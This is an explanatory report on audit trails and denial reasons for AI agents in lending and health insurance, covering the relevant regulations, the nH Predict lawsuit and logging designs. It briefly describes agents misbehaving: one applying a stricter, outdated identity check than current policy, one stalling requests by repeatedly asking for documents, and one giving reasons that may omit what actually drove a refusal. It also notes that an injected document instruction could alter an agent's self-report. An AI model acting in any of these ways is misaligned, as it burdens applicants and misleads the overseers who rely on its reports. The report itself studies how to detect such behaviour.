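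Alongside the GDPR, the European lender in the running example has to consider a newer duty under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, which covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 other than mortgages. Member states had to adopt national laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. Applicants rely on the national law, so the lender needs to know when its country's version took effect.

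Article 18 requires lenders to assess whether a consumer can repay. If that assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can obtain human intervention from the lender, which includes:

- a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision;
- a chance to give their own point of view;
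- a review of both the assessment and the decision on the loan.

A lender that refuses an application must tell the consumer without delay. If it used automated processing, it must also say so and inform the consumer of the right to a human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision. The applicant in the invented case would learn of these rights from the refusal letter, but would still have to ask for the explanation.

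Article 18 can still apply when a clerk properly reviews every file and makes the final decision, as can Article 86 of the AI Act, though Article 22 of the GDPR cannot. Because Article 86 is only a fallback, Article 18 also makes it less important for consumer loans.

Article 18 also requires lenders to document and keep their assessment procedures and the information they used. They must base the assessment on information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and may not include health data or the other sensitive categories. If the note in the running example attributed the employment gap to an illness, the lender could not use that detail even with the applicant's consent. The lender would have to keep it from the agent or be able to show that it played no part in the assessment.

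Article 18 entitles applicants to a fuller explanation than Regulation B does, and to a review of the decision, but only on request. American applicants automatically receive the reason or an offer to provide it, but they have no general federal right to have a person reconsider the decision.

### What supervisors must be able to reconstruct

The rules on records have different readers, who want to reconstruct different things.

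| Rule | Who reads the record | What they must be able to reconstruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation B, section 1002.12 | The CFPB, bank supervisors, and courts in a dispute | What the lender used to evaluate an application, and what it told the applicant |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | The SEC, FINRA and state securities regulators | The original of any record that the broker later changed or deleted |
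| FINRA's 2026 oversight report | FINRA's examiners | What an agent did and decided, and how the firm supervised it |
| MiFID II, Article 17 | National financial regulators in the EU | How a firm set up and controlled its trading algorithm; for high-frequency trading, every order in sequence |
| Model-risk guidance, SR 26-2 | US bank examiners | How a model works, how the bank tested it and where it is unreliable, but not for generative or agentic AI |

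Regulation B comes closest to covering the individual decision. For 25 months after notifying a consumer credit applicant, the lender must keep the application, any other recorded information it used to evaluate it, and copies of the notice and the reasons. The applicant has five years to sue, so a lender that deletes everything after 25 months may have to defend a refusal with no evidence.

Under the official interpretation, a lender whose computerised system decides mechanically, using only items entered from a written application, may keep those items instead of the whole application. For a scorecard, that could be a dozen fields. This helps little when an agent reads documents, because everything it read may count as information used in the evaluation. The lender should keep the employment note as it stood when the agent read it, even if a clerk corrects it a week later. The record-keeping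 rule may also cover the chain of thought, since the model writes that text while evaluating the application and then draws on it, but this is open to argument.

Brokers face stricter rules about the form of their records. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates US broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or on their own account. Its Rule 17a-4 long required electronic records to be in a format that nobody could overwrite or erase. Since amendments adopted in 2022, a firm can instead use a system with a complete time-stamped audit trail. The trail must include every modification and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. It must also allow the firm to re-create the original record.

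"Audit trail" has a narrower meaning in this rule than in most writing about agents. It means the history of a record, such as who edited an order ticket, rather than the history of a decision. A firm could therefore comply fully with the audit-trail option without any information about why its agent recommended a share. The rule also refers to an "individual", a term that fits agents badly. If an agent can alter records, the firm should log the agent's identity and version as well as the employee whose account it used.

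The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the industry body that supervises broker-dealers under the SEC. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, warned that AI agents' complicated, multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace or explain. It suggested that firms consider how to track an agent's actions and decisions, where to keep a human in the loop, and how to limit what the agent can do. These suggestions are about meeting existing supervision rules, and the report creates no new rules.

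MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading, defines algorithmic trading to cover any system that decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of orders with little or no human intervention. This would include an agent that places its own trades. A regulator can require the firm to describe its strategies, trading limits, risk controls and tests, and the firm must keep enough records for the regulator to check compliance. High-frequency traders must also keep accurate, time-sequenced records of all their orders, including cancelled ones. Regulators use such records to look for market manipulation and to work out what happened when prices collapse. A log of the sequence of orders can be enough for these purposes because no customer is waiting for an explanation.

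Model-risk guidance addresses a bank's reliance on quantitative models that may be wrong or misused. The US banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, note that the new version excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves them to a bank's general risk management. If a lending agent calls a conventional credit score as one of its tools, the guidance presumably covers the score but not the agent that interprets it. PYMNTS reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. The exclusion is therefore not a sign that examiners will ignore banks' agents.

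### Evidence from one working system

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* is a practitioners' account of trying to meet duties like these with agents in production. Guda and colleagues, who work for a consulting company, describe a system that checked the identities and backgrounds of applicants for a US consumer credit product, a process banks call "know your customer". One agent coordinated others that verified documents, fetched credit data and applied the company's policies. The earlier mixture of fixed rules and manual work handled about 100 cases a day and typically took two to three days per case. With the agents, about four in five cases finished on the same day, and the rest went to human reviewers.

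The logs were good enough for fixing faults but not for explaining outcomes. According to the paper, no agent framework in the deployment recorded each decision well enough to support an adverse-action notice without extra software. One problem was that the logs of tool calls did not include the case number, so an auditor starting from a refused applicant could not find the calls for that case. The team solved this by making every tool call include the case number, which required changing and retesting every tool.

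The harder problem was that several agents contributed to each outcome. One retrieved documents, another interpreted them and a third combined the results. To trace each factor to its source document, the team had to record the messages between agents. It used these messages, rather than records of individual model calls, as its main audit evidence.

The advice would help the two-agent version of the invented lender, in which one agent assesses the application and another writes the letter. If the assessing agent's message mentioned both the ratio and the employment gap, but the letter mentioned only the ratio, the record would show that the writing agent left out the gap. If the message mentioned only the ratio, the record would not show whether the gap had influenced the assessment. With a single agent, there are no such messages to record.

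Internal audit also found that the agents had been applying an out-of-date policy. The compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores, but a reviewer had not yet approved the new document, so the agents kept requiring the check. Each decision would have looked consistent with the policy on record. A lender therefore needs to record both the policy version the agent used and the version that should have applied that day.

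Guda and colleagues then prove that, under stated assumptions, an automatic check passes a case only if its record satisfies five conditions. These include an unbroken sequence of events, a current policy and a recoverable set of "factors" behind the decision. The most important assumption is that no tool or model call bypasses the logging. They acknowledge that a complete record can still describe a wrong decision.

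The published algorithm has a further gap for adverse-action notices, because the component that makes the decision also supplies the factors, and the check confirms only that they are on record. If that component is a language model, the factors may be only its own account of its reasons. The paper proposes comparing the recorded factors with those the policy would lead to, which could expose a refusal that the policy did not support. This would not help with the invented loan, where the policy permits either outcome.

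The team's design would largely avoid the problem in a different way, by removing free text before any data reach the model. The employment note would never have reached the agent. The drawback is that a human has to handle cases that need information outside the fixed fields.

All this comes from one deployment, and the paper does not name the frameworks or say how many there were. The operational and audit records are confidential, so nobody outside can check the results. The claim that the improved records met adverse-action requirements rests on internal reviews rather than an examination by a regulator or a court. The system also followed a fixed order of steps and made narrower decisions than a loan officer does. The finding that ordinary logs lack a link to the case is believable because it does not depend on special circumstances, but it would be unsafe to conclude that every current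 framework has the same defect.

### The notice for the refused loan

Suppose the invented lender were American, with the same policy and the same applicant. Working from the agent's written reasons, it might send this:

> We cannot approve your loan application. The principal reason is excessive obligations in relation to income. We relied in part on a report from [name, address and telephone number of the credit agency]. The agency did not make this decision and cannot explain it. You can ask the agency for a free copy of your report within 60 days, and you can dispute anything in it that is wrong or incomplete.

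The full letter would also contain the standard notice about discrimination, the name of the responsible federal agency and, if the lender used a credit score, the details of that score. The stated reason comes from the sample checklist and fits a ratio of 38.75%. If the agent refused because that ratio was too close to the 40% limit, the stated reason is accurate and that single line meets the lender's duty.

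The official interpretation covers almost this situation. Sometimes a scoring system neither approves nor refuses an application but places it in a "gray band" for a person to judge. If that person refuses it, the reasons given must come from both stages. The invented policy differs because its first stage is a simple ratio test and its second is an agent, but the principle easily extends to it. The ratio put the application in the band, and if the employment gap then decided the outcome, the notice has to include the gap.

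None of the ready-made reasons quite describes a gap in employment. "Temporary or irregular employment" is the closest, but it would be wrong for someone who held a permanent job before the gap and holds one now. The lender should write "gap in employment" under "Other".

If the gap was a principal reason for the refusal and the lender leaves it out, the notice breaches Regulation B even though its one stated reason is true. Acting on incomplete information, the applicant might cut their existing debt payments by €50 a month and apply again. Their ratio would fall to 880 ÷ 2,400, or about 36.7%, which is still within the band, and the agent could refuse them again because of a note they have never heard of. If the note is mistaken, they won't know to correct it.

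The omission could also conceal discrimination. Regulation B forbids lenders from assuming that people in a given group are likely to have children and lose income as a result. An agent that treated a past parental leave as a sign of future interruptions in income might be making that assumption. The stated reason, "excessive obligations in relation to income," would not reveal this to the applicant.

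The source of the note also matters. If a credit agency or another outside company supplied the information about the gap, the lender may owe a further disclosure under the FCRA, and the action log should show the source. If the lender's own staff wrote the note, the adverse-action notice may be the only document that would reveal the note's role.

Regulation B requires a lender to give the reasons that actually affected its decision, so if its agent opened a note about an employment gap, the lender has to find out whether the gap made a difference. Listing the gap as a precaution every time the agent opens such a note would be inaccurate when the gap had no effect, and it would lead applicants to explain their employment history when they should be reducing their debts.

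## Audit trails and denial reasons in healthcare

When an insurer's AI agent helps to refuse coverage for a treatment, several people may need records of what it did. The patient wants to know the reason, the clinician who signs the refusal has to check the evidence, and a privacy officer may have to find out who opened the medical file. US health law covers these needs in separate rules, so an insurer can comply with one set while breaking another.

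### Who opened the file

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the main US medical privacy law. Its Security Rule applies to healthcare providers, health insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. The rule's audit controls standard, section 164.312(b), requires these organizations to have hardware, software or procedures that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic patient data.

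The Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces HIPAA, describes typical audit logs in *Understanding the Importance of Audit Controls* (2017). They show which files a user opened, which records the user created, read, edited or deleted, and when and from which device the user logged on. HIPAA's Security Rule does not specify what to collect or how often to review it, so each organisation decides based on its own risk analysis.

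Healthcare audit logs help catch intruders and staff who look at files without a good reason. Suppose an insurer's agent opens a patient's therapy notes at 14:02 and recommends denying rehabilitation at 14:03. A compliant log could show only that the agent's account read the notes, without including the recommendation or the reasons for it.

HHS proposed in the Federal Register (2011) to entitle patients to an "access report" compiled from access logs, but it never adopted the proposal. The sample entry gave a date, a time, the name of the person who had opened the record and the word "Viewed". HHS decided not to require the purpose of each access, because existing systems did not capture it and staff would have had to type in a reason every time. It also believed that patients mostly wanted to know who had looked at their records. About a fifth of those who commented on the question thought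 the purpose was essential.

The workload objection is much weaker for agents, since software can attach a case number and a task to every request without slowing anyone down. But the proposal would have allowed the log to name only the organisation when one internal system drew data from another. In a hospital with a dozen agents, such an entry would not identify which one read the file.

### The dispute over six years

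Practitioners disagree about whether the Security Rule's documentation requirement covers the logs themselves. eCFR's *§ 164.316 Policies and procedures and documentation requirements* (2003) requires an organisation to keep for six years both its written security policies and a record of any "action, activity or assessment" that the rule requires it to document.

HIPAA Certify, a compliance vendor, says that HHS's enforcement office has consistently applied the six-year retention period to audit logs. But D3Rx, another vendor, offers medical practices a template policy that treats six years as the legal period for policies and records of log reviews, and keeping the underlying logs that long as the practice's own choice.

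The wording favours D3Rx. The audit controls standard requires organisations to have a mechanism that records activity, but not to document each event. It would be odd to fix how long a log must be kept when the rule doesn't specify what it must contain. The other side can reply that a log entry is, in ordinary language, a written record of an activity. The standard also requires organisations to examine their logs, which they could not do if they deleted them every night.

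HHS's 2011 proposal also gives the narrower reading some support. It would have required organisations to keep access logs for three years, and HHS asked whether they could produce three years of reports when the new right began. HHS would have had little reason to ask this if it thought the Security Rule already required six years of logs. Bloomberg Law's *The HIPAA Accounting NPRM and the Future of Health Care Privacy* went further, objecting that HHS was wrong to presume that the rule required organisations to track every access.

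Keeping access entries for six years is still the safer choice, because they are small and a regulator might take the broader view. This reasoning does not extend to the agent's prompts and copies of clinical notes, since HIPAA's audit controls do not require them in the log.

HHS proposed a more detailed standard in January 2025 as part of a new Security Rule. *Proposed Changes to the HIPAA Security Rule*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes it as a separate standard for audit trails and system logs. The final rule is no longer on HHS's current agenda and will not be issued before July 2027, according to *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) by the EHR Association, a trade body for makers of electronic health records. HHS confirms that the existing rule applies until then.

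### The reason for a refusal

Insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. Since January 2026, a rule from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) has required many of them to give the doctor or hospital a specific reason for each refusal. The reason should be specific enough for the doctor or hospital to understand the refusal and know how to resubmit or appeal. The rule covers Medicaid, plans on the federal insurance marketplace, and Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. It does not cover drugs. Most of the insurers under the rule must decide within seven days, or 72 hours in urgent cases.

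Patients get their own notice under other rules. A Medicare Advantage plan that refuses a service must state its specific reasons in understandable language and explain how to appeal. When a plan stops paying for care in a nursing facility, the patient first receives a notice that coverage is ending and gets a detailed explanation only after appealing, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). That explanation must include the coverage rule and the facts about the patient that led to the decision. The plan must provide it by the end of the day on which it learns of the appeal, so a log that takes a week to interpret would be of little use.

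Under the Department of Labor's claims regulation, a patient whose employer health plan denies a claim can ask for free copies of everything relevant to it. "Relevant" includes material that the plan considered or generated while making the decision, even if it did not rely on it. Under that definition, the patient could ask for much of an agent's trace, including any reasoning text the plan holds. Regulation B gives credit applicants no comparable right.

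Some rules also restrict how an insurer may reach its decision. Since 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have had to base medical necessity decisions on the individual's circumstances, including medical history, the treating physician's recommendations and clinical notes. CMS explained in guidance that year that a plan may use an algorithm to assist, but may not refuse care based on a larger data set instead of the patient's own condition. A plan therefore cannot end coverage solely because of a predicted length of stay. A physician or another suitably qualified professional must review any refusal on medical grounds before the plan issues it. CMS proposed further safeguards for AI in late 2024 but left them out of the final rule in April 2025.

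To show compliance, a health plan needs evidence that the agent retrieved the clinical notes, and an action log can provide it. However, the log can't show whether the notes or the predicted length of stay led to the recommendation.

### State laws that reserve denials to clinicians

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide medical necessity, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Insurers may use AI to support the review, but the tool must not rely solely on group data, and state regulators must be able to inspect it.

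Under the law, an agent can approve a request alone but cannot refuse one. The word "delay" in the law could cover more than insurers expect. For example, an agent that keeps returning a request for extra documents makes the patient wait without refusing the request.

Texas has prohibited the use of automated systems to make adverse determinations, even in part, since September 2025. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Under the GDPR, meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22, but in these states a denial without such involvement is unlawful. The insurer's main defence is therefore a log of what the reviewer opened and decided.

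These laws do not protect everyone. Federal law displaces most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, and employers that pay for their workers' care directly are also exempt from most state insurance law. A Californian on Medicare Advantage has to rely on the CMS rules and the plan's terms.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, is the best-known lawsuit over coverage denials made with algorithms, and it is based on the terms of the insurance plan. It concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how long a patient will need nursing-facility care. The tool is a predictive model, not an agent, but the case shows which records a court considers relevant when patients allege that software made the decision.

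According to Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (2026), nH Predict compares each patient with a database of about six million others. After Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

The often repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from the complaint. The figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure cannot be applied to patients who did not. Potter also reports that across all Medicare Advantage insurers, more than 80% of appealed prior-authorisation denials in 2023 were reversed. A 90% rate is therefore not far from the industry norm and is poor evidence that this tool was at fault.

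UnitedHealth says that nH Predict does not deny care. According to the company's February 2026 memorandum, about 2,000 care coordinators can approve care but not deny it, and about 122 physicians, called medical directors, make every denial. Coordinators use the tool to plan discharges and to help decide when they will review whether a patient still needs care. The company says the physicians do not rely on the tool.

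In February 2025, the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. It let two contract claims continue because UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The patients then asked for a wide range of internal records, and UnitedHealth objected to many of the requests. A magistrate judge ruled on the disputed requests on 9 March 2026 in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026).

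| Records | Ruling | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How nH Predict works, its goals, and whether its makers meant it to replace physicians' judgement | Disclose | The use of the tool is at the heart of the case |
| Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines | Not required | Not relevant to the contract claims |
| Policies and training on nursing-facility claims since January 2017 | Disclose | They may show what changed when the tool arrived in 2019 |
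| Evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors who recommend on care | Disclose | Directly relevant to the claims |
| Reviews of nH Predict by UnitedHealth's internal AI board, and the board's members | Disclose | They bear directly on the company's alleged conduct |
| Names of staff who decided to end coverage | Disclose for 300 patients | Covering the whole proposed class would involve thousands of employees |

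The judge had to consider whether each request was relevant and whether the work it required was proportionate to the case. The central question is who made the decisions. Source code would be little help in answering it, because the same code could run whether physicians ignored its estimates or copied them. Staff incentives are much more informative. Potter reports that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the tool predicted. A coordinator who risks discipline for missing such a target has a strong reason to follow the tool, regardless of the written policy.

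A claim that the tool was inaccurate or discriminatory might well have made its data and rules relevant, so other companies should not assume that courts will always let them withhold such information. The order also covers the period before UnitedHealth used nH Predict. A US Senate investigation found that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and the tool, a comparison that requires the earlier records. An insurer that introduces an agent should therefore keep its previous policies and denial rates as well as the agent's logs.

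Nobody has yet ruled on whether nH Predict made the decisions, and the court has not certified a class, which would let the patients sue on behalf of everyone affected. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that on 1 September the judge let UnitedHealth amend its answer and moved the deadline for the patients' experts to 14 October. The amendment adds a defence that challenges the damages because regulators had approved the rates. The patients opposed the amendment in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026). Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), from May, the patients must ask for class certification by 31 December 2026, and the case should be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may slip, because the judge asked both sides in September to propose new ones.

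Humana, another large insurer, faces a similar suit over the same tool. The *Scheduling Order* (2025) in that case allows arguments on class certification until 22 December 2026.

### What clinicians learn about their tools

A doctor who sees a warning that a patient may develop sepsis needs to know whether to trust it. Since January 2025, federally certified health-record software that offers predictive tools has had to give users 31 facts about each tool. According to *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), from the health-technology blog Nonalgorithmic, these "source attributes" include who built and funded the tool, which patients it is for, the data it learned from, its known limits and how well it performs.

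This requirement is still in force in early December 2026, but the government will remove it within weeks. A deregulatory rule, HTI-5, abolishes what Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, calls AI model cards. It also ends developers' duty to apply risk management to these tools, as Nonalgorithmic reports. These changes are part of a larger reduction that cut 14 certification criteria and revised seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The rule appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 27 December, with some parts following on 1 January 2027, according to *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) from ONC, the office that runs the certification programme.

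The source attributes described a tool in general and did not explain individual outputs, so removing them does not change what an agent's log contains. But a clinician reviewing an agent's recommendation also needs to know whether the tool works for similar patients, and the log of a single run does not include that information. Hospitals will have to ask for it in their contracts.

Federal device law still gives vendors of software that advises clinicians an incentive to show the basis of each recommendation, which the source attributes never required. Such software can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely primarily on them.

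### European rules on devices and health records

In the EU, software with a medical purpose usually counts as a medical device. The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to describe the device's purpose, performance and remaining risks in the instructions for use. It imposes no general duty to log each output or explain it to a patient. The AI Act's logging duties are due to apply to many AI medical devices from August 2028. An insurer's AI agent that only decides on coverage would generally not be a medical device, because its purpose is administrative.

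The European Health Data Space Regulation of 2025 sets logging rules for electronic health records that are closer to HIPAA's audit controls, but more specific. Record systems must include a standard logging component that records who accessed the data, which categories they viewed, when, and where the data came from. Patients will be able to see who opened their records, much as HHS proposed in 2011. Most of these rules apply from March 2029, and some types of record follow in 2031. The rules do not require logs to record why someone accessed the data or what they concluded from it.

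To learn the reasons for a refusal, European patients rely mostly on national health law, the GDPR and, where a public body uses AI to assess eligibility for healthcare, Article 86 of the AI Act. The Cross-Border Healthcare Directive is a narrow exception. Under it, a national health insurer that refuses to authorise care in another member state must give a properly reasoned decision that the patient can challenge.

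### One request for rehabilitation

In a hypothetical case, a Medicare Advantage patient is in hospital with a broken hip, and the hospital asks the plan to pay for 20 days of rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility. Medicare covers this only if the patient needs skilled care every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only as an inpatient there.

The plan's agent reads the request and a physiotherapist's note that the patient can walk 40 metres with a frame but cannot climb stairs. It looks up the Medicare criteria and obtains an estimate that similar patients stay nine days. It also opens an eight-year-old psychiatric record. It does not open the social worker's note that the patient lives alone on the third floor of a building without a lift. The agent recommends denial because the patient could have therapy at home, and a physician at the plan must now decide.

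| Item in the log | Patient's notice | Physician's review | Privacy audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physiotherapist's note | The facts that counted, in plain words | Full text | That the agent opened it, and when |
| Social worker's note | Its contents, if they affected the decision | A warning that the agent did not read it, with a link | No entry for the agent |
| Medicare criteria | The rule applied, in plain words | Full text and version | Nothing |
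| Nine-day estimate | Disclosed if it was a reason, though it cannot be the only one | The figure, its source and its limits | Which patient data the agent sent to the tool |
| Psychiatric record | Nothing, if it played no part | A note that the agent opened it, without the text unless it is relevant | Which account opened it, when and for which case |
| Agent's recommendation | Nothing by default | Full text, with links to the evidence | Nothing |
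| Physician's decision | The reasons the physician adopted | The physician's own reasons, recorded at the time | Which records the physician opened |

The patient's notice should draw on the physician's decision, not the agent's recommendation. Suppose the physician reads the social worker's note and rejects the idea of therapy at home, but still refuses the request because the hospital has not shown a need for daily skilled care. A system that copied the agent's text into the letter would give the patient the wrong reason. The patient might then appeal by describing the stairs, when the useful step would be to ask the hospital for better evidence of the daily need.

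The physician needs the most complete clinical extract, including evidence the agent missed. If the screen showed only what the agent had read, the stairs would look like a minor detail, and the physician would have no reason to ask where the patient lives. The plan can use the log to support the warning by comparing the available documents with those the agent opened.

An insurer's privacy officer needs almost none of the clinical text to review an agent's access to patient records. HIPAA requires insurers to limit their use of patient data for coverage decisions to the minimum necessary, so the officer has to ask why an agent handling a broken hip opened a psychiatric record. An ordinary access entry would show that the agent opened the record, and an attached case number would show that it was working on a hip fracture. The officer can then ask the agent's operators to restrict what it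 can open. Copying the psychiatric record into the audit file would only expose it to more people.

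## What to record so that a decision can be explained later

Credit, health and data protection law require different documents, but an organisation can produce most of them from one good record of the agent's run. It has to collect the material while the agent works, because some of it soon disappears as credit files change, staff correct notes, and vendors replace their models.

### What to record at each event

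Before the agent handles its first case, the lender should start numbering every version of its lending policy, its prompts and the agent itself. It should also keep the old versions, so that someone reading "policy version 7" in a log can look up that policy. Each application also needs a case number that the software attaches to everything the agent does on it. The logs of Guda and colleagues' finance agents lacked this link.

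The lender then makes an entry for each event as it happens.

| Event | Fields to record | Question they answer later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run starts | Case and run numbers, time, agent's identity and version, who or what started it, application data as received | Which run produced the decision, and from what data? |
| Document retrieved | Search query, document's identifier, version and source, hash, saved copy or link to one | What did the agent read, and what was in it that day? |
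| Tool call | Tool and version, inputs, full result or error, time | Where did each figure come from? |
| Policy lookup | Version used, version that should have applied | Did the agent work from the right rules? |
| Model call | Exact input, prompt version, model requested, model that answered, settings, output | Could someone repeat this step? |
| Message between agents | Sender, recipient, full text | Did information get lost or change on the way? |
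| Human review | What the reviewer saw and opened, times, authority, decision and reasons | Did a person really decide? |
| Outcome | Decision, reason codes, the agent's original wording, the letter sent | What did the lender decide, and what did it tell the applicant? |

The hash of a text changes if even one character of the text does. If the lender stores the hash of the employment note when the agent reads it, the lender can later prove that a saved copy has the same text. The lender can't rebuild the text from the hash, so someone must also keep a copy.

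In *From Rights to Runtime*, Navaie suggests also recording, for GDPR purposes, each step's purpose, its lawful basis, the region the data went to, and any legal mechanism for sending the data abroad. These fields would help show whether the lender was entitled to use each item of data, but they would not explain the refusal.

The lender should also record when something did not happen. If nobody reviewed the refusal, the entry should read "human review: none", because a blank could equally mean that the logging failed. The lender should record blocked requests too. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for agents in banks' security centres that logs every refused access together with the rule that stopped it. A lender that bars its agent from medical notes could use such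 entries as evidence that the restriction worked. The design also never changes an old log entry, and instead adds each correction as a new entry that refers to the original.

### The log and decision record of the refused loan

The abridged log below records the invented refusal. It omits the earlier model calls in which the agent chose each tool, and points to saved copies in the trace instead of reproducing their contents.

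| No. | Time | Event | Content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10:02:07 | Run starts | Application 1182, instalment €310; lending agent 3.1, prompt 12 |
| 2 | 10:02:09 | Credit file request | Existing payments €620 a month; reply saved, hash 9c2e… |
| 3 | 10:02:12 | Income check | Net income €2,400 a month; reply saved, hash 07d4… |
| 4 | 10:02:14 | Policy lookup | Lending policy 7, the version in force; hash b81a… |
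| 5 | 10:02:15 | Note opened | Note on an employment gap, version 1; copy saved, hash 51f7… |
| 6 | 10:02:19 | Model call | Input: entries 1 to 5; same model requested and received; output: refuse, payment ratio 38.75% |
| 7 | 10:02:20 | Outcome | Refused; code "excessive obligations in relation to income"; agent's wording saved; human review: none |
| 8 | 10:02:21 | Letter sent | Copy saved |

Few people who deal with the applicant will want to read even this much, so they need a *decision record*, a short, structured account of one decision. The lender's software can fill it in from the log as soon as the run ends.

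| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Decision | Application 1182 refused by lending agent 3.1; no human review |
| Figures used | Income €2,400, existing payments €620, instalment €310 (entries 1 to 3) |
| Rule | Policy 7: approve up to 35%, refuse above 40%, use judgement in between |
| Result under the rule | 38.75%, so the agent used its judgement |
| Also read | Note on an employment gap (entry 5) |
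| Reason the agent gave | Payment ratio |
| Checks | Arithmetic and policy version confirmed; effect of the note not established |

The "Checks" field matters most because it shows the clerk answering the applicant's letter that the lender still has to find out whether the note affected the decision. If the record contained only the reason code, it would look complete and the clerk would have no reason to doubt it. If the lender does find out whether the note had an effect, it should add the answer as a new dated entry.

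The "Also read" field serves a similar purpose, because it keeps the note in view without listing it as a reason.

### Who writes the log, and how much it holds

A developer can have the agent describe its own actions or have the surrounding platform record them. The platform is the better choice for recording facts, because the agent's description is itself model output. It can omit a step or misstate a figure, and a malicious instruction hidden in a document could change it.

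*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes a convenient way to build platform logging. The developer wraps each function that the agent can call in code that writes a log entry before the call, after it, and if it fails. The agent can't skip the wrapper, and the developer doesn't need separate logging code for each tool. But the wrapper records only what the developer includes. Yu's sample code stores the time, session, function name and stage of the call, but not the inputs or the result. Used unchanged, it would show that the lender's agent requested a credit file, but not that the file listed payments of €620.

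Yu also wants the audit trail to cover why the agent acted, which a wrapper can't observe. So the platform can ask the agent for a short reason with each important action and store the answer in a field marked as the agent's own statement, separate from the facts the platform recorded itself.

Platform logging is complete only if everything passes through the platform. Companies often route model calls through a gateway, a program that sits between their software and the model vendor. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, written for a company that sells such a gateway, Wang (2026) concedes that a gateway misses planning, document retrieval and tool work that the agent does locally. If the lending agent read the employment note straight from the lender's own database, a gateway would not log that step separately. The note's text might still appear in the log of the next model call, but only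 if the gateway saved the full input.

The next choice is whether to copy content into the log or store a reference to it. Copies keep the evidence together, but they expose sensitive data to everyone who can open the log. Fatouros and colleagues store references to sensitive evidence wherever they can. This is safe only if the referenced content does not change. Thousands of decisions can refer to one saved version of the lending policy, but an applicant's live customer record may change after the decision. The lender should therefore save a copy of such data at the time of the decision in a separate store with tighter access, and put its location and hash in the log.

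A lender that uses several agents must also decide whether to concentrate on recording model calls or the messages that agents send each other. Messages are shorter and easier to read, and they show what one agent told another, which is why Guda and colleagues relied on them for audits. Model calls contain everything the model received, including material it never passed on, so anyone who wants to repeat the decision needs them. The lender would do well to keep both and let reviewers start with the messages.

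Navaie lists slower responses and the expense of computing and storage among the drawbacks of recording all this, and suggests recording only a sample of low-risk events. Sampling is reasonable for routine status checks but not for refusals, because a lender that traced only one refusal in ten would be unable to explain the other nine properly.

### What OpenTelemetry records and leaves out

Developers usually use an existing trace format. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common field names for data about running software, so that monitoring tools from different companies can read the same trace. A trace is made up of *spans*, each of which records one operation with a start, an end and a set of named fields. Spans form a tree. In an example from OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, the agent's run is at the top, with a span below it for each model call and each tool call.

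OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* works well for recording what ran. It has fields for the agent's name and version, and for settings such as temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies. It also has separate fields for the model requested and the model that produced the response. A difference between the two can reveal that the vendor supplied another version.

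Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, software should not capture prompts or outputs unless a developer turns this on, because they are often large and sensitive. Recording the inputs and results of tool calls is also optional. With the default settings, the lender's trace would show that the agent called a credit tool, an income tool and a model, in what order, and how long each call took. It would not contain the €620, the €2,400 or the text of the note. For a retrieved document, the conventions recommend recording at least an identifier and a relevance score, but neither shows what the document contained on the day of the decision.

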